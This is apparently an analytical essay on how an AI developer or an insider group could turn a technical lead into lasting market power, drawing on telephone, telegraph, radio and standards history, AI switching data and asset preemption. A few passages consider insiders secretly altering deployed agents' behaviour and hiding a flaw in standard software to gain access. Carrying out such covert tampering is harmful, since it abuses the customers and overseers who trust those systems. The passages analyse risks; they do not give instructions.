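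Bell's network did not keep competitors out. There were 80 of them in 1894 and over 3,000 less than ten years later, according to remarks published by the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator. Annual growth in the number of telephones per thousand people rose from 9.7 percent to 23.7 percent. The average price of Bell's local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1910. By 1907 Bell had only about half of the country's telephones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. *The Competitive Years* gives Bell an even smaller share a little over ten years after the patents expired, with 1.28 million customers against more than 2 million for the independent companies.

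Bell had nearly every telephone when this began, and its subscribers generally could not call the independents' subscribers. The independents still managed to start, although by the logic of the messaging example this should have been very hard. Many of them began in places that Bell did not serve, as Cybertelecom's *AT&T's Kingsbury Commitment and the end of telephone competition* (2017) describes, so their first customers had no older network to leave. People also made most of their calls to others nearby, so a network covering only one town was still useful. Where two networks served the same city, businesses might keep several telephones, which was clumsy and expensive but let them join an independent network without giving up Bell.

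In 1907 Vail returned to run AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies. Its long-distance lines gave it an advantage over the independents, though the signal was still weak. According to Satkowiak, writing in the cable industry's trade press, Vail moved AT&T's research to New York in 1910 to improve the signal, and AT&T refused to let independents connect to its long-distance service. AT&T also bought up rivals and gained control of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. The federal government responded with an antitrust suit.

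AT&T settled on 19 December 1913, when its vice-president Nathan Kingsbury sent a letter now called the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell $30 million of Western Union stock and to let independents connect to its network. The Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* adds that AT&T would sell an equal share of lines for every new local system it acquired. CircleID's *100 Years of Monopoly Phone Service* (2013) explains that AT&T also agreed to avoid acquisitions that the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, did not approve.

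AT&T gave up little that mattered, although this looks like a defeat. Independents could now use its long-distance lines, but rival exchanges in the same city still did not have to carry each other's local calls. A purchase with the regulator's approval was also safer than one the government might challenge in court. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Commission approved them. Broadband Breakfast reports that by 1939 Bell held 83 percent of American telephones and 98 percent of the long-distance wire.

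| Period | What protected Bell | Bell's share of telephones |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1894 | Patents | Nearly all |
| 1894 to 1907 | The network, mostly closed to rivals | Fell to about half |
| 1907 to 1913 | Long distance and purchases of rivals | Rising |
| 1913 to 1939 | Long distance, and purchases with federal approval | Reached 83 percent |

Bell lost about half the market between 1894 and 1907, when it had the network but neither the patents nor the government's approval. Its share began to recover before 1913 because it had long-distance lines and money to buy rivals, so regulation can't explain the whole recovery. After 1913, though, Bell could grow by acquisition only because the government let it. The Mackinac Center argues that the 1913 settlement secured AT&T's control. One would expect a free-market think tank to argue that, but the timing gives the argument some support.

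Bell's position also took decades to build. Vail began in 1878, and the law that allowed the mergers came 43 years later. The government took that position away in 1984, when it broke up AT&T.

### How often pioneers fail

Bell survived the loss of its patents, but almost half of the market pioneers in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) failed. The study, by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories and used historical records rather than databases of surviving firms. Companies that became early market leaders did much better, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Earlier researchers had missed this, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, because the failed pioneers had been forgotten and many of the "pioneers" in their samples were followers.

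Later research also cast doubt on the advantage of being first. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon showed in 1997 that studies were far more likely to find an advantage if they measured market share. When they excluded those studies and some others with doubtful designs, they found no evidence of an advantage. In 2003 William Boulding and Markus Christen found that being first reduced long-run profits on average.

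These averages cover many industries, most of which have little in common with AI. A 2016 study of European mobile phone companies offers a closer comparison. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Jaime Gomez, Gianvito Lanzolla and Juan Maicas found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Lanzolla and Fernando Suarez had earlier concluded that pioneers do best where the market and the technology change slowly. AI developers release new generations of models several times a year.

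### Do AI customers switch?

The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of AI models through one interface. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked its traffic through 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had existed in February. The lead among suppliers passed from Anthropic, which reached 50 percent early in the year, to Google, which had just over 40 percent by the middle, and then to xAI after it released a cheap coding model in August.

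OpenRouter's customers can switch suppliers unusually easily, which is part of what they pay for. The marketplace works like the converter in the messaging example and charges a 5.5 percent fee on the credits they buy. Its users are also mostly app developers, often at young companies. A bank that has spent a year getting one supplier through security review is unlikely to switch as readily.

Even on OpenRouter, Anthropic's customers were quick to change models but stayed with the company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while other companies' models lost hardly any traffic. In an earlier analysis, *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found it puzzling that customers stayed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input (a token is a piece of a word) and scored 60.4 percent on a coding test,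 while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or that brand and integration with coding tools kept people using it. If customers stayed only because Claude was better, they would leave once it no longer was.

A network effect breaks when customers use several suppliers at once, so it matters how many do. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of those firms gave over 90 percent of their use to a single model, so they seem to have been experimenting with other models more than dividing work among them. OpenAI's models were also the only ones widely used on Azure in that period, so many firms with several models probably had only one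 supplier.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues make the strongest claim for lasting advantage in *State of AI* (2025). They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they have a commercial interest in the market they describe. Most users in their data left quickly. But about 40 percent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, a far higher share than among users who started later. Their explanation is that when a model is the first to do a job, customers build their systems around it and stop looking for alternatives. They think a model can win customers this way only until other models catch up.

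If they are right, a short lead can win loyal customers. But 60 percent of even these users had left by the fifth month, and anyone who came back at all counts as having stayed, even if they did most of their work on a rival's model. On the other hand, someone who moved up to Anthropic's next model counts as having left. The people who try a model in its first weeks may also just be heavier users. And five months is about as long as it takes rivals to catch up, so the data are little help in judging what happens afterwards.

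Spending by larger companies shows the same mixture of loyalty and turnover. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of what enterprises spend on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025. Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21. Yet only 11 percent of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had. (The figures appear to come from surveys by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.)

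These numbers are compatible because the market was growing. Suppose a company has half of a market and keeps all its customers and their current spending, but wins none of the new spending. When the market has doubled, its share is 25 percent. Switching costs protect the business a supplier already has, so they are worth less in a young market than in one where every customer has settled on a supplier. A company that leads in AI before most of the spending has begun can keep all its customers and still end up a minor supplier.

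### Memory, integrations and permissions

Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier and concerns models that customers call from their own software. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) describes AI model markets as dynamic over the past three years, but adds that users will keep benefiting only if switching costs stay low. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with access to a customer's files and accounts, could raise those costs.

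An agent that remembers its user can get better at serving that user, which Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) describes this as a loop in which more use produces more data about the user, which improves the product for them and leads to more use. Integrations also make it harder to leave. OpenAI has created a subsidiary, backed by $4 billion, whose engineers work inside customer companies and build AI systems around how those companies operate. Permissions make switching harder too, because a company that has let one agent read its email and pay its invoices has to decide again whether to trust another.

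But AI can also do much of the work of switching. Suppose a customer pays $50,000 a year more than a rival would charge, and moving would take $100,000 of engineers' time. The move pays for itself in two years, which many managers would consider too slow. If AI does nine-tenths of the engineering, the move costs $10,000 and pays for itself in about ten weeks. Once the rival has caught up, it can supply the AI that does this work. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, which would also make it easier to find another supplier and agree terms.

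AI can't do much about switching costs that come from a supplier's refusal to cooperate. A supplier can decline to export an agent's memory or hold a customer to a three-year contract. Common technical protocols for agents would help with integrations, and a law could give customers the right to take their agent's memory with them. Without such a law, suppliers have a strong incentive to make memory hard to move, and this will probably be the main thing that keeps customers from switching agents.

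### Who would keep the customers

Suppose a company still has most of its customers ten years after rivals catch up. The insider group's members can make money by selling shares, but the contracts belong to the company, so the group otherwise benefits from them only while it controls the company.

The permissions that customers give AI agents may be an exception. If a few people can secretly change how an agent behaves inside thousands of customers' systems, they have power over those customers without owning the company that supplies the agent. They have even more power if one of the customers is a government that depends on a single supplier. They keep this power only while the agents stay in use and nobody notices the change.

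A capability that the group keeps secret can't attract users directly, since nobody can get used to a product they have never seen. Secrecy also uses up selling time. If a rival will release an equally good system eight months from now, a company that releases today has eight months in which customers can get it nowhere else. If the company's insiders keep the system to themselves for four months first, it has four. (Releasing early may help the rival to copy it, so the true cost of waiting is probably a little lower.)

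The insiders could instead use the secret system to improve the company's ordinary products, for instance to write better software or work out which discount would win over each customer. Customers would then get used to those products without knowing how the company made them. But customers would still sign up at their own speed. A hospital that normally takes nine months to choose a supplier will still take about that long however good the sales pitch is, and by then a rival may have an equally good system.

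## Technical standards and shared infrastructure

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something that lets products from different makers work together, such as the shape of a plug or the format of an email. Rivals tend to refuse a company's standard if they expect the company to use it against them, so the owner often has to give up control of the standard to get it adopted. Without that control, the company gains little lasting advantage from having rivals build their products on its design.

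### Agreeing on a standard

Suppose two AI companies want their agents to work together. Company 1 has designed standard A, and company 2 has designed standard B. The first number in each cell of the table is company 1's gain, and the second is company 2's.

| | Company 2 uses A | Company 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 uses A** | 10, 6 | 2, 2 |
| **Company 1 uses B** | 2, 2 | 6, 10 |

Both companies would rather agree on a standard than not, but each prefers its own. Game theorists call this a coordination game with conflicting preferences. If the companies choose simultaneously without talking, there is an equilibrium in which each picks its own standard two-thirds of the time. They then match in only four cases out of nine, and each gains about 4.7 on average, less than the 6 it would get by accepting the other's standard.

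A company wins by committing first. If company 1 has already built A into products that thousands of customers use, company 2 can no longer hope to persuade company 1 to switch. Adopting A is worth 6 to company 2 and refusing is worth 2, so it adopts A.

Company 2 should also consider the fees it could face after adopting A. Suppose that leaving A later would cost it 3. Leaving would then give it 2 − 3 = −1, so company 1 could charge fees of up to 7 before company 2 preferred to leave. If company 2 expects this, it will refuse A from the start and keep its 2. It will agree only if company 1 can convincingly promise to charge less than 4, for example by publishing the standard under a licence that lets anyone use it free of charge.

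Banks faced this choice in the 1970s, when they still sent each other payment instructions by telegram and telex. The bank now called Citibank moved early, developing a replacement called MARTI that it hoped to sell to the others. European banks and Citibank's American competitors worried about becoming dependent on MARTI (Farrell and Newman 2019), so they built their own system, SWIFT, and ran it as a cooperative. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, when it had about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

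### Three kinds of control

SWIFT's founders wanted cheaper and safer messages, but they also created a *hub*, a point through which most of a network's traffic passes. Farrell and Newman argue that whoever can direct a hub can watch the traffic (the panopticon effect) and cut somebody off (the chokepoint effect). They call using these powers against others weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

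A company can control a standard without controlling a hub. It helps to separate three things it might have:

- **Ownership of the standard**, through patents or copyright. The owner can charge for permission to use it, or refuse permission, until the rights expire or a court or regulator intervenes.
- **Control of revisions.** Whoever decides what goes into the next version can favour some products over others, but the current version goes on working.
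- **Ownership of the infrastructure**, such as the cables, exchanges or servers that carry the messages.

Unlike a technical standard, infrastructure gives its owner a *chokepoint*, a part of a shared system that others must pass through and the owner can close. The internet's basic protocols are free for anyone to use, and no company can withdraw them. But Farrell and Newman report that 97 percent of internet traffic between continents travels through roughly 300 cables. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of these cables near Egypt, which shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

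In Farrell and Newman's account, companies build hubs to make money, and governments can then use them as weapons. To do this, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operator. The United States could make internet companies hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to order them to cut other countries off. With SWIFT, it could do both as long as its European allies agreed.

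### Britain's telegraph cables

British firms had a near monopoly on undersea telegraph cables in the late nineteenth century. American, French and German firms competed with them across the North Atlantic from the 1880s, so by then Britain was not the only country that could lay a cable. Yet the main British group, Eastern and Associated, stayed dominant on most other routes until the 1920s, about forty years after Britain lost its technological lead.

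Copper wire on the seabed needs insulation, and the best insulator for most of this period was gutta-percha, a latex from a tree native to Malaya. Malaya was a British colony, and according to IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, control of the supply undoubtedly contributed to Britain's cable monopoly. That control was far from complete, since Britain relied on Southeast Asian collectors and traders who knew the forests and traded on their own terms. A London company that started insulating cables in 1848 soon dominated the business.

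Laying or repairing a cable in deep water takes a specially equipped ship. Bruton writes in *British cable telegraphy in World War One* that Britain and its companies owned most of the equipment for cutting and repairing cables. A foreign company could therefore buy a cable and still have trouble keeping it working during a war.

A long cable route also needs several landing points, because the signal weakens with distance, and each landing needs a government's permission. Britain had colonies along most of the useful routes, so it could give itself permission and refuse others. Its planners designed the "All-Red Line", a network that circled the world by 1902, to land only on British-controlled territory, though Bruton thinks they may occasionally have compromised. The British government also underwrote a cable from Suez to Karachi after the Indian rebellion of 1857, according to King's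 Collections' *Submarine telegraphs*.

In 1911 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British government on strategy, calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 telegraph cables to isolate Britain and 15 to isolate Canada. That same year, Britain planned to isolate Germany, which had far fewer cables. *Zimmerman Telegram* (Cox, 2016) describes the aim as forcing Germany to use radio or other routes.

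Britain declared war on 4 August 1914. According to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*, the cable ship Alert left Dover before two the next morning and within hours had cut off almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world. Meanwhile, censors were taking up posts in cable offices from Cornwall to Hong Kong. In Britain, 180 censors handled 50,000 messages a day, and another 400 worked at 120 stations overseas. The system handled 80 million messages over the whole war.

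Britain used both of the hub's powers within days. Its most famous interception came in January 1917, a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico and offered it American territory. The telegram travelled through Britain, where codebreakers read it. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war, although the National WWI Museum and Memorial's *Zimmermann Telegram* also treats American anger at Germany's submarine attacks as an important cause.

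Britain's position in telegraph cables took about half a century to build, from the first cable across the Channel in 1851 to the completion of the All-Red Line. It weakened when radio let people bypass the cables. Germany had already been developing radio to avoid depending on British cables, and in the 1930s competition from shortwave radio, together with the Depression, almost bankrupted the cable companies.

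The Eastern Telegraph Company's shareholders earned good money from its cables for decades, but in August 1914 the British government put a censor in the company's offices and decided whose messages got through.

### Marconi's radio stations

Guglielmo Marconi tried to get a similar hold over radio at sea, and to do it much faster. From about 1900 his company leased equipment to ships and supplied the operators. Except in emergencies, it forbade them to exchange messages with stations that used a competitor's equipment. Marconi had the most shore stations, so a shipping line that wanted to reach land had good reason to choose him. Bell was using the same tactic at the time by refusing to connect independent telephone companies.

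Marconi already had capable competitors, especially in Germany. In 1902 Prince Heinrich, the Kaiser's brother, was sailing home from the United States on a ship with German wireless equipment, and Marconi's stations reportedly would not take his messages. The following year the German government invited other powers to a conference in Berlin. Most agreed that shore stations should accept messages from all ships, regardless of the ships' equipment. Britain and Italy, which had ties to Marconi, did not sign.

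At a second Berlin conference in 1906, more than two dozen countries, including Britain, signed a treaty that required ships and shore stations to exchange messages whichever radio system they used. It took effect in July 1908. Britain still refused to accept the same duty for messages between ships, and governments did not extend the rule to those until 1912, after the Titanic sank. Marconi's company remained large and profitable, but after about eight years it had lost the power to refuse to exchange ship-to-shore messages with rival systems.

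Britain kept control of its cables while Marconi had to open his stations, probably mainly because Marconi's exclusion was a company rule and the barrier to bypassing the cables was physical. Marconi's operators could already hear German ships, so governments could end the exclusion with a treaty requiring them to answer. To get around Britain's cables, governments had to find insulation, buy ships and obtain landing sites across several oceans, or wait for a new technology.

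Marconi also needed the consent of the countries he was excluding, because his shore stations stood on many governments' territory and each government could decide who ran them. Britain, by contrast, owned the landings on the All-Red Line, so no conference in Berlin could give orders to a British cable office without Britain's agreement.

Marconi and the British cable companies also differed in when they used their power. Marconi refused messages every day, which gave shipping lines and navies a constant reason to organise against him. The British cable companies carried foreigners' messages for a fee in peacetime, so most customers had little to complain about until the war. French and German officials saw the danger and paid for their own cables, but they didn't have enough by 1914.

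### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It is a common format that lets an AI application use outside tools and data, so that someone who writes a connection to a database, say, needs to write it only once for every AI product that supports the format. Anthropic's competitors adopted it, including OpenAI for ChatGPT and Google for Gemini. A little over a year after the release, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers using MCP and over 97 million downloads a month of the software for building on it. (Automated systems make many such downloads, so this doesn't mean 97 million people.)

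On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced another 97 members.

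The transfer did not change who decides what goes into MCP. Anyone can propose a change, under a process that the Model Context Protocol (2025) project introduced that July, and a group of core maintainers votes on proposals. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, two lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove core maintainers. One, David Soria Parra, created the protocol with a colleague at Anthropic. The other, Den Delimarsky, was working at Anthropic when the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced in April that he was becoming a lead maintainer. The same announcement named an engineer from Amazon Web Services as a new core maintainer.

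These maintainer roles belong to individuals. No company has a reserved seat, nobody has a fixed term, and a maintainer who changes employer keeps the role. Under the succession procedure in a Model Context Protocol proposal, if one lead maintainer leaves, the remaining one chooses the replacement. This is an unusual position for an insider group to hold, because the company's board couldn't recover the role by dismissing its holder. However, the Linux Foundation's project company must approve any change to the governance rules.

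But the veto doesn't give the lead maintainers much power, because MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and change it. Suppose they blocked a feature that made it easy for users to move an agent's memory to another supplier. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could publish a version with the feature and use that instead. They would have to agree on the new version, which is the coordination game again, and the veto matters roughly as much as that agreement is hard to reach. It probably wouldn't be very hard for companies that already share a foundation.

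A veto may still be useful for keeping others out. A contract long gave the American government an implicit veto over ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet domain names. According to Farrell and Newman, the veto was mainly meant to stop other governments or international bodies from taking over, rather than to interfere in everyday decisions.

MCP has no hub that all messages must pass through. When an AI application queries a company's database, the message goes to that company's server without passing through Anthropic or the foundation, so Anthropic can't read or stop it unless the application is its own. The nearest thing to a hub is the official registry, where people can look up available servers. Applications don't currently need the registry to connect to a server. If agents one day connected only to servers it listed, whoever ran it could shut a business out by removing its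 entry.

### Identity and payments

Other agent protocols have followed a similar path. Google released Agent2Agent, a format for communication between agents, in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. That September, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user digitally signs what an agent may buy. The same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases made inside a chatbot. Both are open for others to use. In October, Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell an approved shopping agent from an unwelcome bot.

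Identity and payment are more likely than tool use to create chokepoints, since they usually need a third party. An agent's claim to be trustworthy means little unless somebody vouches for it. If most shops accept only the agents on one list, whoever keeps that list can put an agent out of business, even if the list's format is public. An open protocol can describe a payment, but a card payment still goes through a network such as Visa or Mastercard, which Farrell and Newman count among the crucial hubs of finance. The companies that already own payment networks may therefore be best placed to gain from these standards. To control a chokepoint, an AI developer would have to replace those networks or become the body that vouches for agents.

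### Does openness prevent a chokepoint?

Supporters of open standards would reply that this worry is misplaced. In their view, companies adopted MCP because nobody could close it, and if Anthropic had kept the power to shut them out, they would have built something else, as banks did when they created SWIFT. The argument is convincing for the protocol itself. It also fits the coordination game, where company 2 accepts the other company's standard only if it expects to lose less than 4 by doing so.

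SWIFT's later history shows a limit to this argument. The banks owned it jointly so that none of them could exploit the others. In the 1990s SWIFT turned away the French post office, La Poste, saying it wasn't a traditional bank. The European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly, and SWIFT had to open its network. Farrell and Newman point out that even more institutions then joined and came to depend on it. Losing access therefore became more harmful, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

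Open access rules stopped SWIFT's members from shutting out a competitor for their own benefit, but governments could still order it to shut out a country. The same could happen to an open AI protocol if most of the servers or identity checks behind it were in one country. That country's government, rather than the people who wrote the protocol, would then have the power to shut others out.

### Exporting the whole system

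The American government is trying to export standards and infrastructure together. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for selling complete AI systems abroad. Groups of companies would offer packages that include chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and government lenders could help finance them. The department launched the programme that October and asked companies how it should work. One stated purpose is to get other countries to adopt American technology and standards before they choose a competitor's.

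How much control this would give the United States depends on the details of each package. If a model runs in an American data centre, the supplier can cut off a foreign customer the same day. If the buyer has the chips and a copy of the model on its own territory, both keep working after a dispute, but the buyer would lose updates, repairs and replacement chips. That leverage is closer to Britain's control of cable ships than to its censorship. The model might not be too hard to replace, since downloadable models soon match the best closed ones, but the chips would be much harder to replace while few companies can make good ones.

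Shared infrastructure takes a long time to set up, because governments have to negotiate the deals and companies have to build the data centres. The resulting power would mostly belong to the American government, which decides what companies may export. An AI developer's executives could cut off a foreign ministry's access to their model, but their own government could order them to restore it.

### What unreleased AI could add

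A group with a much better AI system could do the technical part of standard-setting very quickly. It could draft a full specification, write software for it in every common programming language, and convert thousands of existing products to the new format. It could also predict each competitor's objections and revise the draft to address them.

This would make a standard more attractive. In the earlier example, company 2 gains 6 from using standard A. If company 1 also supplies finished software that saves company 2 work worth 2, company 2 gains 8 and would accept later losses of just under 6 instead of just under 4. The group could therefore keep somewhat more control over the standard and still get it adopted. But company 2 would wonder why the help was so generous, and once its own AI had caught up, it could write the software for standard B just as easily.

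The finished software could contain a hidden flaw, which would give the group access to other people's systems without owning any infrastructure. Something like this may have happened before. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a method for generating random numbers, and cryptographers soon suspected that the National Security Agency could predict its output. Leaked documents later strengthened the suspicion, and NIST dropped the method in 2014. The group could easily lose this access, though, because competitors who caught up could search the code with equally good AI, and finding the flaw would give everyone a reason to abandon the standard.

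AI cannot consent on behalf of the other companies. The core maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) meet every two weeks, so a four-month lead covers eight or nine meetings, however many drafts the group brings to each. Under the project's rules, an outsider normally needs six months as a member and another six as a maintainer before becoming a core maintainer, although the lead maintainers can appoint people directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares technological change on this scale to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Competitors who felt that rushed might adopt whatever was ready, but they might equally put off the decision.

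Better AI also does little to speed up building a hub. Britain needed landing sites and Visa needed shops to accept its cards, and both had to get permission or agreement from many people. A group that wanted a chokepoint within a few months would do better to buy an existing hub than to write a standard and wait for a hub to form around it.

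## Buying scarce assets before their price rises

Buying assets is usually quicker than persuading people to adopt a new technology, and a leader in AI may know before anyone else which assets are worth buying. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, explained how an inventor can profit from such knowledge without selling the invention. His example is Eli Whitney, who in 1794 patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds. Whitney and his partners spent years suing people who copied it, with little success. But Whitney was the first to know that cotton would soon be much cheaper to process, so he could have bought land suitable for growing it, or sites where merchants would need warehouses, and sold them once the gin had spread.

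Every planter who copied Eli Whitney's cotton gin cost him a fee, but if Whitney had bought cotton land, the copying would have made that land more valuable. An AI leader could gain in the same way by buying the best sites for data centres, because its rivals will want those sites more once they have caught up.

Hirshleifer distinguishes *foreknowledge*, knowing early what everyone will eventually learn (such as next year's weather), from *discovery*, finding something that would otherwise stay hidden. An AI developer's insiders can have both, because they know what the next model can do before its release, and the model may discover a better battery material.

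In one of Hirshleifer's examples, people trade claims to next year's corn that are valid only if a particular event happens. Each claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn. Someone with 200 units secretly learns that the event will happen and spends all of them on about 667 claims. When the news gets out, the price rises to 0.5 and the claims are worth about 333 units. Nobody has grown any more corn, so the gain comes from the people who sold the claims too cheaply. The speculator wants the news to spread after buying the claims, because the price won't rise until it does.

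The AI leader could also sell the information itself, which takes less capital than buying the assets. But buyers would want proof, since anyone could claim to know the future.

### How much early knowledge is worth

Suppose an insider group learns that a new kind of power station will work, and that it needs a particular type of land. All the land of this type is worth $1 billion today. Owners raise their prices as they notice somebody buying, so a group that acquires a share *f* of the land pays 1 + 2*f* times today's price on average, and 1 + 4*f* times today's price for the last plot. When the news comes out, the price settles at 1 + *g* times today's price. The group's gain, in millions of dollars and before interest, is

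1,000 × *f* × (*g* − 2*f*).

| Own money | Borrowed | Share of land bought | Gain if the price doubles | Gain if it rises by half | Gain if it falls 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0 | 1.0% | $9.6m | $4.7m | −$3.1m |
| $10m | $40m | 4.6% | $41.6m | $18.7m | −$17.9m |
| $100m | $0 | 8.5% | $70.8m | $28.1m | −$40.2m |
| $375m | $0 | 25.0% | $125.0m | $0 | −$200.0m |
| $500m | $0 | 30.9% | $118.0m | −$36.5m | −$283.7m |

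If the group invests $10 million without borrowing, it roughly doubles its money when the price doubles. If it also borrows and invests $40 million, its gain is more than four times as large, but a 30 percent fall in the price wipes out its $10 million and leaves it owing about $8 million. A group with $500 million earns less than one with $375 million, because it pays more for the last plots than they will ever be worth.

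Buying in secret keeps owners from raising their prices. In the mid-1960s, Walt Disney's company bought about 27,000 acres in central Florida through shell companies, mostly for under $200 an acre. A newspaper identified the buyer in October 1965, and the price of nearby land rose sharply. The company still owns most of the land it bought.

Even a well-informed buyer can be wrong about prices. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney knew about the cotton gin but not about everything else that might affect the price of cotton. In a more recent example, Google published a paper in March 2026 on TurboQuant, a method that cuts the memory AI models need while running by up to a factor of six. According to Clubic's *OpenAI a signé des deals pour 40% de la RAM mondiale*, shares of the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix fell 5 and 6 percent that night. Somebody who had known about the paper in advance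 could have predicted the fall, but a bet that memory would stay cheap would have done badly, because the shortage was worse by the autumn.

The size of an invention is a poor guide to how far it will move prices. Hirshleifer mentions that a minor change in locomotives could lead a railway to choose a different route, enriching some landowners and ruining others. An insider group might therefore profit more from an unremarkable engineering result than from a famous one.

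### Outbidding a newcomer for a patent

An asset can also be worth buying to keep it from someone else. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described the best-known case in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982).

Suppose a company earns 100 from the only product in its market, and an inventor is selling the patent on a close substitute. If a newcomer buys the patent, the two companies will compete and earn about 48 each. The patent is therefore worth about 48 to the newcomer but 52 to the incumbent, whose earnings would otherwise fall from 100 to 48. The incumbent outbids the newcomer and may then leave the patent unused. This works whenever one company would earn more alone than two competitors would earn together.

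The incumbent can lose the patent to a newcomer if their products are less alike. *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2022) gives a model from which such cases can be calculated. With moderately different products, the two companies might earn 64 each if they compete, while the incumbent would earn 100 from its existing product without competition. An unused patent is then worth only 36 to the incumbent and 64 to the newcomer, so the newcomer wins. If the incumbent instead sells both products and earns 133, the patent is worth 69 to it, and it wins. But if making both products in one company adds costs that reduce the total to 125, the patent is worth only 61 to the incumbent, and the newcomer wins.

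Uncertainty also helps newcomers. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) found that when nobody knows who will succeed or when, the incumbent invests less than its challenger and so wins the patent less than half the time. The usual explanation is that a new product would partly replace the incumbent's existing profits.

*Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) makes a different objection, which is that if companies can resell patents, whoever is best at research wins the race and the two sides can trade afterwards. One company still ends up with the whole market, but it could be either of them. An AI developer with a clear lead may well be the best at research, so Salant's result is more encouraging for it than Gilbert and Newbery's.

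In most industries, though, an AI developer is the newcomer. If its unreleased model invents a better battery, a battery company may offer more for the patent than the developer could earn by making batteries. If the developer sells, it will have money, but the battery company will keep control of its market. There is some evidence that such sales happen. *Creative Destruction and Productive Preemption* found signs, in data on patents granted to individuals and small firms, that established companies bid against each other for the best inventions.

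The developer would know better than others what to buy. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) note that a monopolist isn't always aware of the technologies that might compete with it. A group with better AI could search for these technologies and buy the patents before the monopolist understood the danger. The head start this takes depends on how much luck is involved in research. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, an arbitrarily small lead is enough to keep rivals out in models where the outcome of research is certain.

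### Memory chips

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced partnerships with Samsung and with SK, the group that includes SK hynix. The two memory makers planned to expand production towards a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. (A wafer is a silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips.) The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* estimated world capacity at about 2.25 million wafers a month, so OpenAI seemed to be claiming two-fifths of it.

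But the agreements were letters of intent and did not oblige OpenAI to buy anything. Clubic reports that neither memory maker knew the other was signing one. Within weeks, one French shop raised its price for a home computer memory kit from €139 to more than €340. Clubic attributes the increase to the agreements, but it also reports that the manufacturers had already moved much of their production to chips for data centres, so prices might have risen anyway.

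Hirshleifer's speculator buys first and then spreads the news, but OpenAI announced its plans before it had a firm contract. If the announcement raised prices, it raised them for OpenAI too. OpenAI may have had little choice, because it needed the manufacturers to expand and couldn't have hidden an order of that size for long.

A year later, OpenAI still had no publicly announced firm contract. Chief executive Sam Altman visited Samsung and SK hynix at the end of October 2026 and left without a new supply agreement, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. By then Samsung had sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the memory used alongside AI processors) that it would make in 2027. SK hynix described its output as effectively committed through 2029, although The Tribune's *Altman turns to Samsung, SK as AI expansion faces chip supply challenges* says some of it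 was still under negotiation.

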